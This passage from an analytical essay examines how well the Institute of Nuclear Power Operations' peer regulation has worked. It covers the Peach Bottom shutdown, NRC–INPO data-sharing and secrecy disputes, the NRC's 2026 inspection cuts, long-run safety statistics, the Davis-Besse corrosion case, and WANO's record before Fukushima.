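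### What INPO told the owner's board

In April 1987, at the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. Management blamed the plant and its operators, but INPO and the panel soon disagreed. They thought the trouble began at head office.

Pate presented this view to a committee of the company's board on 28 August, at the committee's request. He said the recovery plan included many good steps and might persuade the NRC to allow a restart. But he also said the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed, and he did not expect the improvements to last.

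The chief operating officer travelled to Atlanta two weeks later to rebut Pate. He said an outside consultant had studied the matter in depth and found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the head of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said his firm had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. Pate took the contradiction as another sign that senior managers could not face their own part in the failure, and did not accuse either man of lying.

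INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in September and gave it another 5. When its staff presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the chief operating officer refused to let INPO see the records of the internal investigation. He relented after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts.

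Pate then wrote the January 1988 letter, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. INPO asked for the letter to be made public, although it normally keeps such correspondence confidential. Austin resigned as president on 3 February, about three weeks after the letter.

The chief executive, J. Lee Everett, also left. His open letter to employees, which introduced Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, said the company could not address the plant's leadership and culture in isolation. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette held Everett's post by September 1988. An NRC memorandum of March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, records new managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, about half of them from outside the company.

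### Whether INPO's pressure worked

INPO's pressure did not work before the shutdown. INPO detected the decline 27 months earlier and described its causes well, but its private warnings produced only improvement programmes and a one-point rise in the grade. The fine and warnings from the regulator, the NRC, were no more effective. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC took away its right to run the reactors.

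INPO had not used all its own powers by then. Pate's chronology records many approaches to the two top executives before March 1987, but none to the board of directors. His first recorded briefing of directors came five months after the shutdown, at their request. An earlier letter to the board might have worked, but it might also have failed, because directors of a company with two running reactors would have had less reason to doubt a chief executive who assured them that the problems were being dealt with.

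INPO's intervention probably did make a difference after the shutdown. The timing of Austin's resignation suggests the letter hastened it, and INPO had given the directors a detailed account of failings that management was playing down. But the NRC had also rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting in September 1987, so the directors could see that the existing management might never get permission to restart. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, wrote in September 1988 that the reactors would stay shut until the agency was satisfied about public safety. They were still shut in March 1989, two years after the order.

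## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind INPO, and the secrecy of INPO's reports

The order to shut down Peach Bottom had to come from the NRC. Unlike INPO, the NRC writes binding safety rules, decides who gets an operating licence, and can fine a company or close its plant.

But INPO can ask for more than the law requires. Suppose a plant's cooling pumps pass every required test but break down twice as often as the pumps at the best plants. An NRC inspector may find no violation to cite, but an INPO evaluator can still give the plant a lower rating and ask the chief executive why he puts up with the breakdowns.

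Both bodies also warn plants about faults that could recur elsewhere. The NRC issues a bulletin when it wants plants to act, and generally requires a written reply. It issues an information notice when it only wants them to know about a problem. INPO circulates its own event reports, which are confidential, while the NRC's notices are public.

### What the two bodies have agreed

The NRC and INPO have had a written agreement on sharing operating data since 1981. In *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, Dircks (1981) told the commissioners that all parties had signed. The NRC and INPO have widened and renewed the agreement several times. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO has five appendices and is not legally binding. A later version took effect in September 2013, according to a translation by JANSI (2016), a Japanese nuclear safety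 body.

Under the 2007 terms, INPO expects utilities to let NRC inspectors read its evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers can read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. NRC staff may watch an INPO evaluation if the utility agrees. The NRC leaves INPO to follow up its own findings, and steps in only when it has no other reasonable way to handle a significant safety problem. If an INPO evaluation uncovers a violation, the NRC treats it as if the company had found it, which usually means a lighter penalty and so gives companies less reason to fear a thorough evaluation.

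The NRC also said it intended to minimise its duplication of INPO's inspections, in areas it considered appropriate. The agreement therefore lets private inspections replace some public ones, although the NRC can depart from the agreement whenever its duties require.

The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training. NRC rules require utilities to train and qualify their staff, and the memorandum describes INPO-managed accreditation as "a means but not a requirement" for complying. The NRC still examines reactor operators before it licenses them, and it agreed to observe at least one accreditation visit a year. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had delegated some of its authority over training to INPO, "so to speak". However, the NRC can still inspect a training programme directly.

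### What Congress's auditors found in 1991

In May 1990 two congressmen, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO whether the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. A House subcommittee had complained the month before that the NRC licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant's safety. The NRC replied that it did not need to review every INPO document, because utilities already had to report serious problems.

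From June 1990 to February 1991, GAO examined the NRC's files on INPO and documents that both organisations supplied, and interviewed officials at both headquarters. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use an INPO report in rare instances but could not give an example. They described INPO's findings as very general and said resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time, already knew about any significant safety problem.

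This method could have missed informal reliance on INPO, because an inspector who skipped a pump room that INPO had just checked would probably not have recorded the reason. But the NRC had tightened its rules while GAO was at work. From August 1990, resident inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, compare it with the NRC's own results and record that they had read it. They could not take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action.

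GAO did find that INPO evaluations had earlier replaced some NRC inspections. The NRC sent Performance Appraisal Teams of six to ten experienced inspectors to examine how a plant's managers controlled its work. It inspected three plants this way in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. It then cut the number to between three and six a year, because INPO had begun similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more comprehensive. The reduction was small compared with the roughly 6,000 other inspections the NRC carried out each year. But the teams also judged how effective INPO was, so the cut weakened the NRC's check on INPO.

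The NRC later scrapped the teams for a different reason. In the mid-1980s the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the system that supplies water to its steam generators, after a series of equipment failures and operator errors. A Performance Appraisal Team had inspected the plant in 1984, but the NRC's programme focused on management and had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The agency switched to inspections that followed a single safety system from design to testing. INPO's evaluations resembled the inspections the NRC had dropped, so the new ones may have examined things that INPO's did not.

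GAO's main criticism concerned the NRC's information notices. The NRC was issuing about 90 a year, but in about 12 cases over two years it had decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Such a valve could leak and disable a safety system. INPO sent out its own report first, and the NRC dropped the notice.

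Operators lost little from this, since they had INPO's warning. The public lost some information, but less than the number of missing notices might suggest, because utilities had to report such events to the NRC and anyone could read those reports. But a reader would have had to connect events at several plants to see that the NRC thought the plants shared a problem.

GAO recommended that the NRC issue notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, and GAO's web page for the review, *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), lists the recommendation as implemented. The 2007 memorandum is less strict, since it lets the NRC take INPO's coverage of an issue into account but not drop a notice solely because of it.

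### The argument over secrecy

INPO officials told GAO that publishing their reports would make plant staff less candid. A utility that expected public criticism would become defensive and might aim to satisfy the regulations instead of exceeding them. INPO also measures plants against a standard of excellence, so its reports focus on shortcomings, and newspaper coverage of them could make a good plant look dangerous. Publication would push INPO into acting as a regulator.

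Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group within the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act, then challenged their secrecy in court. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in March 1990 a federal district court ruled for the NRC. According to GAO, the court found that the agency would be less effective if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO.

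In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington voted seven to four to uphold the secrecy of INPO's reports. It held that commercial information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could abuse this rule, because an agency could accept voluntary submissions of information it had the power to demand. The majority answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

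The test depends on what INPO customarily releases, so the judges did not have to decide how much publication would reduce candour. The case concerned event reports that the NRC held. INPO's plant evaluations are even harder to get, because NRC inspectors read them without taking copies and the Act covers only an agency's own records.

INPO's argument about candour is plausible, but plants have remained in INPO even though the utilities' insurer, NEIL, sees the evaluations and can charge the utilities more. NRC inspectors may read the evaluations too. This suggests that plants can stay candid when some people with power over them see the reports. It doesn't show that they would stay candid if the reports were published, since neither NEIL nor the NRC passes them to journalists or to lawyers suing the company.

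Critics were more concerned with who could check INPO than with how it worked. In a letter in the NRC's files, Retire Nine Mile One, a group opposed to a reactor in New York State, urged the recipient to request that the NRC obtain and publish all of INPO's reports on the plant owner's nuclear operations. The group objected that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and that this removed the public scrutiny the law guaranteed. People living near a plant would have no way to find out if INPO had rated it too generously.

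### What the leaked reports showed

In 1993 Public Citizen's Critical Mass project obtained what it said were confidential INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the project concluded that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified, which ranged from rusted components to unrealistic emergency exercises. INPO had cited 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC had addressed 13 of them.

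Public Citizen took this as evidence that the NRC had abandoned tough regulation. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections went beyond the safety matters the agency regulated, so INPO's list would naturally be longer. The project answered that many of the problems did concern safety, since a badly trained operator might fail to prevent a release of radioactivity in an emergency.

The number of omitted problems can't settle this alone, because a training exercise may be unrealistic without breaking a rule, and an inspector may know about a weakness and leave it out of a report. A better comparison would have shown how many of the omitted problems were violations and whether the plants fixed them. The project would not say how it got the documents, so outsiders could not confirm that they were genuine.

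If the reports were genuine, they reflect better on INPO than on the NRC, because INPO listed more faults than the NRC did. A private inspector protecting its members would be unlikely to do that. But the public learned of the difference only because someone leaked the reports.

### The NRC's inspection cuts of 2026

The NRC is now doing less inspection itself. A 2024 law called for more efficient oversight, and an executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. In February 2026 its staff proposed cutting routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) called this the most substantial change since the present system began in 2000. The commissioners approved most of the proposal on 25 March.

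| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site | 2,012 hours a year | About 1,250 hours a year |
| Engineering inspections | 280 hours a year | 175 hours every three years |
| Team review of how the plant finds and fixes problems | Every two years | Every three years, with two fewer inspectors |
| Mock attacks to test security | Led by the NRC | Led by the plant, with the NRC observing, by 2028 |
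| Resident inspectors | At least two per plant | At least two per plant |

The engineering cut is the deepest. The staff wanted to keep an annual inspection of 175 hours, but the commissioners made it every three years at the urging of their chairman, Ho Nieh, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That averages 58 hours a year, a fall of nearly 80 per cent. The 38 per cent total comes from the staff's original plan, so the final figure may differ. The commissioners also kept the problem-solving review, which the staff had wanted to drop. They separately approved the change to the mock attacks, which is described in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

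The staff justified the cuts by citing better performance. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent. Scrams since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in 2000–2004, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. King credits modifications to plants, better maintenance and extra safety equipment, among other things. But plants did this with about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, and that is not evidence that they would do as well with 1,250. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours of inspection are needed.

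Nieh has also appealed to the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and credited INPO with making today's safety and reliability possible. He may well be right about the intrusiveness, but INPO earned its record while a strong regulator was inspecting the same plants, so its success is weak evidence that the regulator can step back.

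Two commissioners who approved the staff's plan had reservations. Crowell wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that INPO's work complements the NRC's independent inspections and should not replace them. He pointed out that the staff's comparison with 2000 did not show a peak of nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. He also recalled a lesson from Three Mile Island that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. Camacho (2026) reported in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* that the agency is again moving resources towards licensing.

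Marzano (2026) warned in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that safety culture can decline quickly without vigilance. He defended annual engineering inspections because they look for hidden weaknesses before equipment fails, and said recent ones had found poor maintenance and gaps in testing. An NRC employee told CNN that the agency's inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed.

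### What a weaker NRC would mean for INPO

The cuts leave the NRC's legal powers intact. It can still close a plant, it still accepts accredited training, and it still requires owners to carry insurance, for which NEIL consults INPO's reports. INPO therefore keeps much of its backing from the regulator, and a utility that defied INPO would still have a great deal to lose.

The NRC will be less likely to notice a problem by itself. In the earlier formula, if *p* drops by 38 per cent, the penalty *F* has to rise by about 61 per cent to deter a firm equally well. The real effect should be smaller, because the NRC has tried to cut the inspections that find least and will keep people at every plant. But a manager who ignores INPO's private criticism will have less reason to expect the NRC to reach the same conclusion.

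INPO could make up some of the difference by inspecting more. So far it has cut back instead, sending teams as small as four people to strong plants. INPO and the NRC are both reducing scrutiny because plants have performed well, and they judge performance from much of the same evidence, so both could miss a decline that does not show up in the data. INPO may also be a poor substitute for engineering inspections, which resemble the ones the NRC adopted after Davis-Besse.

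INPO has not always wanted a more active NRC. In the first half of the 1990s, it accused the agency's regional staff of intruding on the management of many plants, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked its inspector general to investigate. INPO accepted that the NRC could put pressure on a poor performer but said the utility should decide how to improve. INPO's members may welcome lighter inspection for the same reason, even though the threat of the NRC helps INPO discipline them.

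The NRC has raised the threshold for documenting minor findings, and Crowell expects some problems that used to appear in its public reports to appear only in plants' internal records, though companies must still correct them. If the NRC also cites INPO's inspections as a reason to do fewer of its own, INPO's secrecy will be harder to defend, because the public will have a stronger claim to know what INPO finds. But publishing those findings could reduce the candour that makes INPO's inspections useful.

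Marzano concluded that the changes mean "greater reliance on licensees" and asked for a review of the agreement with INPO. Herrera (2026) recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners decided to order one, but only after a wider assessment of the cuts, which is due in December 2028. Marzano had wanted a second assessment in December 2029, when the first full round of three-yearly inspections would be complete. The commissioners also allowed the staff to readjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

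## How far INPO made nuclear plants safer

The typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980. By contrast, at least half of the country's reactors had no automatic shutdowns in 2000. These and most of the other long-run figures come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, compiled from public data, mainly INPO's and the NRC's.

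| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor, median | 62.7% (1980) | 93.4% (2018) | INPO |
| Automatic scrams, median | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) | INPO |
| Unplanned scrams, all reactors | 285 (1988) | 48 (2019) | Trade association's chart |
| Average radiation dose per worker | Level around 1980 | One-eighth of that level (around 2020) | Trade association's chart |
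| Reactors that needed only routine NRC inspection | About 75% (2000) | 100% (end of 2019) | NRC |

The number of operating reactors fell by only about a tenth between 1988 and 2019, so plant closures explain little of the fall in scrams.

Progress has since slowed. INPO's chapter in the NRC's tenth national report puts the median capability factor above 93 per cent at the end of 2024, about where it was in 2018. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were steady and close to their lowest levels. INPO wants to halve the number of consequential events, such as those caused by equipment failures, from the 2021 level, but says this is "proving to be challenging".

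INPO collects some of the data that the NRC uses to oversee plants, so the NRC's figures are not a fully independent check. But plants must report scrams to the NRC, so a scram would be hard to hide. The NRC's count of events that could have led towards a serious accident also fell, by about 60 per cent in 25 years. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a government agency, show about a third as many injuries per worker at nuclear plants as in the rest of electricity generation.

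### What the extra electricity is worth

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. INPO's capability factor is similar, but it ignores output lost for reasons outside the managers' control. If we treat the two as equal, we can work out what the improvement means for a 1,000-megawatt plant:

- At 62.7 per cent, it produces 1,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.627, or about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year.
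- At 93.4 per cent, it produces about 8.2 million megawatt-hours a year.

The difference of 2.7 million megawatt-hours equals 112 days at full power, enough to supply roughly 250,000 American homes. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it is worth about $108 million a year. INPO costs its members about $1.2 million per reactor, so it would pay for itself if it caused just over 1 per cent of the gain.

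A higher capacity factor doesn't necessarily mean a plant is safer, though. Much of the gain came from shorter refuelling outages, which on average now last a third as long as they did in the 1990s. A plant can shorten an outage by planning it better, but also by putting off maintenance.

Scrams are more closely related to safety. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that an abrupt shutdown at high power puts severe mechanical and thermal stress on equipment, which may cause a second failure. Each scram also relies on safety systems that have some chance of failing. If scrams become routine, operators may stop following the emergency procedures.

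### How much the risk of a meltdown fell

The Nuclear Energy Institute also estimated the change in core damage frequency, which is the yearly chance that an accident will damage a reactor's core. It ran each of the NRC's risk models for six common types of plant twice, changing only the data on equipment failures and on the events that can start an accident. One run used current NRC data, and the other used data from before a series of regulatory reforms that began in the 1990s.

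The estimated risk fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 69,000. The smallest improvement was a factor of 2.7, for a General Electric design. The calculation left out new safety equipment and better procedures, so the full improvement may be larger.

The Institute presented this as the effect of "risk-informed" regulation, which concentrates inspection and maintenance on the equipment that matters most to safety. But the calculation only compares failure rates before and after, so the result would be the same whether INPO, the NRC or better-made pumps caused the improvement.

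Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because meltdowns were already so rare that 30 years without one would have been likely even if the plants had never become safer. If 100 reactors ran for 30 years at the average of the six older risk estimates, about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year, we would expect about 0.15 core-damage accidents, and the chance of having none would be 86 per cent. At the newer estimates, that chance would be 97 per cent.

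### Why there is nothing to compare INPO with

Every American utility with a reactor in operation or under construction had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so no similar plants stayed outside to show how its members would have done without it. That rules out the simplest test of INPO, but it also means that members can't look good merely because better companies joined.

The NRC changed a great deal in the same years. After the accident, it called for redesigned control rooms and more training, inspected plants more closely and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an article critical of the industry, reports that the agency hired 146 inspectors. The average refuelling outage grew from about 8 weeks to more than 14, partly because of the tighter rules. Maintenance during these outages helps prevent later breakdowns.

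The credit for better training is hard to divide between INPO and the NRC. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. The number of training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of operating reactors rose by 66 per cent. The NRC pushed utilities to train their staff better, and INPO managed the accreditation of their programmes. Even with perfect records, it might make little sense to credit the improvement to one rather than the other.

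*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment in which the NRC suddenly and permanently became stricter, and state commissions refused to let utilities recover more of their operating costs. But INPO started in the same year as the accident, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

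The 1990s provide a rough test of how much the NRC contributed to plant safety. According to The Nation, Congress pressured the agency after 1994, and the agency's fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. Yet scrams fell from 145 in 1994 to 80 in 1998. If plants had been well run only because of strict enforcement, we might have expected them to get worse. But utilities were still benefiting from earlier spending on equipment and training, and the NRC could still close a plant.

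Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the nuclear fleet and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show how this might happen, for example when a shared report lets one plant fix a fault that has already shut down another. But the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, and there were no American plants outside INPO to check them against.

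In Rees's interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, people in the industry could explain why an executive acted after a bad grade, which can't be learned from counting scrams. But they couldn't observe what the executive would have done without INPO, and people who have invested years in an institution may overrate it.

### Breakdowns before and after Three Mile Island

To study how breakdowns changed after the accident, David and colleagues used operating records that the NRC published for 47 plants in commercial operation before 1976. They divided the years from 1976 to 1991 into 5,349 runs, each lasting from a plant's startup to its next shutdown.

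The researchers estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown at each point in a run, and compared runs that began at a similar time since refuelling and after outages of similar length. Counting breakdowns per year would have been misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a plant that is already shut can't break down. Plants are also more likely to fail in the first days after they restart, and after a long outage for repairs.

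| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Unplanned shutdowns as a share of all shutdowns | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 100) | 100 | 80 | 51 |

The risk fell by about half, mostly after 1985. The researchers thought this timing made it plausible that the reforms had played a major part. Plants normally improve quickly when they are new and then more slowly, but these plants improved faster as they entered their second decade, when there had been time for new training, monitoring and maintenance programmes to take effect.

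The plants that had been least reliable improved the most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. INPO and the NRC probably both concentrated on the worst performers, so we would expect this pattern if either was effective.

This pattern is less striking in percentage terms. The researchers measured the absolute change in risk, which cannot fall far at a plant where it is already low. By a rough calculation from their estimates for each plant, risk fell by nearly 60 per cent at the 15 worst plants and by about 40 per cent at the 15 best. Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck in the late 1970s and then returned to normal. The researchers rejected this explanation because the best plants did not get worse, but a general improvement across the industry could have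 hidden a decline at those plants.

The researchers found it implausible that plants had reduced shutdowns by letting reactors keep running through faults that would once have stopped them. Reactors shut down automatically when conditions pass set limits, and from 1984 plants had to report every event that activated their safety systems. Better instruments did let some plants adjust the limits, but avoiding a needless automatic shutdown is a small gain in safety.

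The study also supports INPO's emphasis on management. At 10 of the 11 sites with more than one reactor in the sample, the reactors did not differ significantly in their risk of a breakdown, while similar reactors run by different utilities often differed widely. Reactors on the same site may have had similar risks partly because they usually came from the same supplier at about the same time.

Peach Bottom's two reactors improved little. Their estimated risk in 1986–91 was still about 95 per cent of the pre-accident average, while the average plant's had fallen to 51 per cent. This is consistent with INPO's view that the plant had been in trouble, but it is not a fair test of the new managers, because those years include the last months of the old management as well as the period after the restart.

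David and colleagues say their results cannot definitively show how much of the improvement came from the reforms. They don't try to separate INPO's work from the NRC's, and their abstract describes the efforts as led by the NRC. INPO may have caused much of the fall in breakdowns, or it may have mainly helped utilities do what the NRC was already demanding.

### When nearly half the reactors changed owners

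From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Others stayed with regulated utilities, so researchers could compare the two groups, which they had no similar way to do when studying the effect of INPO's founding.

Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), a summary of an earlier draft, describes the gain as 10 percentage points, which would be somewhat larger. In that draft, Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

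Even a gain of 10 points at half of the reactors would raise the national average by only five points, whereas the median capability factor has risen by about 31 points since 1980. Most of the improvement also came too early for deregulation to explain it. The median had already reached 91.1 per cent in 2000. Scrams fell from 285 in 1988 to 90 in 1997, more than four-fifths of the total fall between 1988 and 2019. Deregulation therefore cannot account for most of the long-run improvement, which leaves INPO, the NRC and experience as the remaining explanations.

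Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at reactors they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she writes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

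*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined research that used unplanned emergency shutdowns to measure how deregulation affected safety. After correcting problems with the data and methods, it found much smaller effects. When it used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of a plant's sale was no longer statistically significant.

None of these studies measures INPO's effect, because the reactors belonged to INPO both before and after their sale. But they do help test whether self-regulation worked only because utilities barely competed. When nearly half the fleet began to compete, safety at those plants did not noticeably decline. Hausman's explanation is that managers who sell power in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. That reason is strongest for faults that shut the plant down immediately, and weaker for damage that builds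 up unseen while the plant is still earning money.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid

A plant can have good operating figures and still have a serious fault. In the late 1970s, Three Mile Island's first reactor, next to the one that melted, had the lowest risk of an unplanned shutdown in David and colleagues' sample, at a quarter of the average. Yet its cooling system had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident.

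Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose breakdown in the 1980s had led the NRC to change its inspections. In March 2002, workers found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid, and over several years the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, and the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

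During the refuelling in 2000, staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and filters inside the reactor building had kept clogging with rust particles. An experienced visitor who asked where the rust was coming from might have found the leak.

INPO did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, and outsiders cannot tell why because it does not publish its grades. Its evaluators may have missed years of corrosion and given the plant good grades, or they may have given it poor grades and INPO's private pressure again failed to get the problem fixed. Outsiders can better judge INPO's performance at Peach Bottom, where it asked for its warnings to be made public.

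INPO's response focused on safety culture, the values and habits that lead people at a plant to put nuclear safety first. It issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in November 2004 and replaced it in 2012 with a fuller document developed with the NRC and WANO. INPO now expects every evaluation team to review safety culture throughout its visit and to discuss it with the utility's chief executive at the end.

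This addresses part of the problem, since people at Davis-Besse had seen the rust and not investigated it. But INPO was already commenting on Peach Bottom's culture in 1984, so the subject was not new to its evaluators. An evaluator who watches a well-run meeting may still not learn that nobody has properly inspected the reactor's lid.

The case does not show that government inspectors would have done better. The NRC had inspectors at the plant full time, and they missed the corrosion too. The agency had also wanted plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. Still, the NRC had pressed for the inspection that led workers to the cavity, and that inspection looked for a particular kind of crack in the nozzles.

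We can't judge how often peer inspection fails from the near miss at Davis-Besse alone, because a fault that INPO catches early seldom becomes news. The Nation describes a report on 14 later near misses, at American plants in 2010, by David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. He found inadequate training, faulty maintenance and failures to investigate problems, all of which INPO's programmes are meant to prevent.

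Davis-Besse is mainly evidence against relying only on broad evaluations and performance data. A team that judges how a whole plant works may notice weak management years before an accident, as INPO did at Peach Bottom. But it is less likely to find a hidden leak unless someone also inspects the equipment closely, and the NRC cut that kind of inspection most in 2026.

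## Copies of INPO: the world's reactor operators and offshore oil

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. The closest comparison is with INPO's copies abroad and in other industries, which adopted only parts of its model.

In May 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Their reason was the same as INPO's. WANO's managing director says in a set of slides, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012), that operators had realised an event at one plant would affect every plant.

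Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to WANO, which had 120 members in 2012. It has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, it circulates reports of accidents and near misses, arranges technical help, and sends teams of experts from other operators to review each plant. Its first peer review took place in 1992, in Hungary, but it did not require members to accept reviews until 2006.

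WANO had much less power over its members than INPO had over its own. An American utility that ignores INPO risks a poor grade in front of other utilities' chief executives, a higher premium from the insurer the utilities share, and trouble with a regulator that can close its plant. WANO's members worked in about 30 countries, under regulators of very different strength, and no single insurer covered them all. WANO also did not grade plants, and decided to add grades only after the accident at Fukushima.

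### What peer review missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a 46-foot tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that kept its reactors cool, and three of them melted down. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had run preliminary simulations suggesting that it had seriously underestimated the danger from tsunamis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), TEPCO did not follow up on the simulations and reported them to Japan's nuclear regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Japanese operators also knew that the Blayais plant in France had flooded in 1999 and that European plants had strengthened their defences afterwards.

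WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world by 2011, so it had been to Fukushima Daiichi at least once, though it is not clear when. Felgate (2011), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, an earlier version of the slides, reported that 21 stations had missed WANO's goal of a review every six years, and that some of these had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. He did not name them. About 30 of the world's roughly 440 reactors were sending WANO no event reports, although it asked for only one per reactor per year. American plants were sending INPO 30 to 40 each.

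A more recent review might not have helped. According to INPO (2012), the Fukushima plants were in good condition before the earthquake, with well-maintained equipment and tidy work spaces, so a visiting team would probably have been impressed. The fatal mistake was an assumption about how high the sea could rise. At the time, WANO's reviews did not cover a plant's design, its emergency planning or its ability to manage a severe accident. The reviewers would have known about the 2008 simulations only if TEPCO had told them, and TEPCO had not yet told its own regulator.

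INPO might well have missed the problem too. Its evaluators mostly judge how people run a plant, and they did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. In the United States, the NRC is responsible for checking whether a plant's design can withstand floods and earthquakes. The Carnegie Endowment found that Japan's regulator had failed to review TEPCO's simulations, so the accident is as much evidence about weak government regulation as about peer review.

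WANO's weakness is clearer in how its members handled warnings they already had. Felgate listed earlier cases of nature overwhelming a plant's defences, including the flood at Blayais, a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004, and an earthquake in 2007 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. He asked whether the industry should have been better prepared. He also reported that 62 per cent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to lessons already available. INPO requires its members to act on its most serious reports, and its evaluators check that they have. An operator that WANO reviewed once in ten years had little reason to fear such a check.

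When WANO did press its members, they responded. Six days after the tsunami, it told them to check whether each plant could cope with floods, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Operators replied for every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant. They reported 218 gaps involving equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake but that was not built to survive one, and another 151 involving severe-accident equipment that was badly stored or positioned. Felgate did not break these down by country, so we cannot tell whether INPO's members had fewer.

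### How far WANO has reformed

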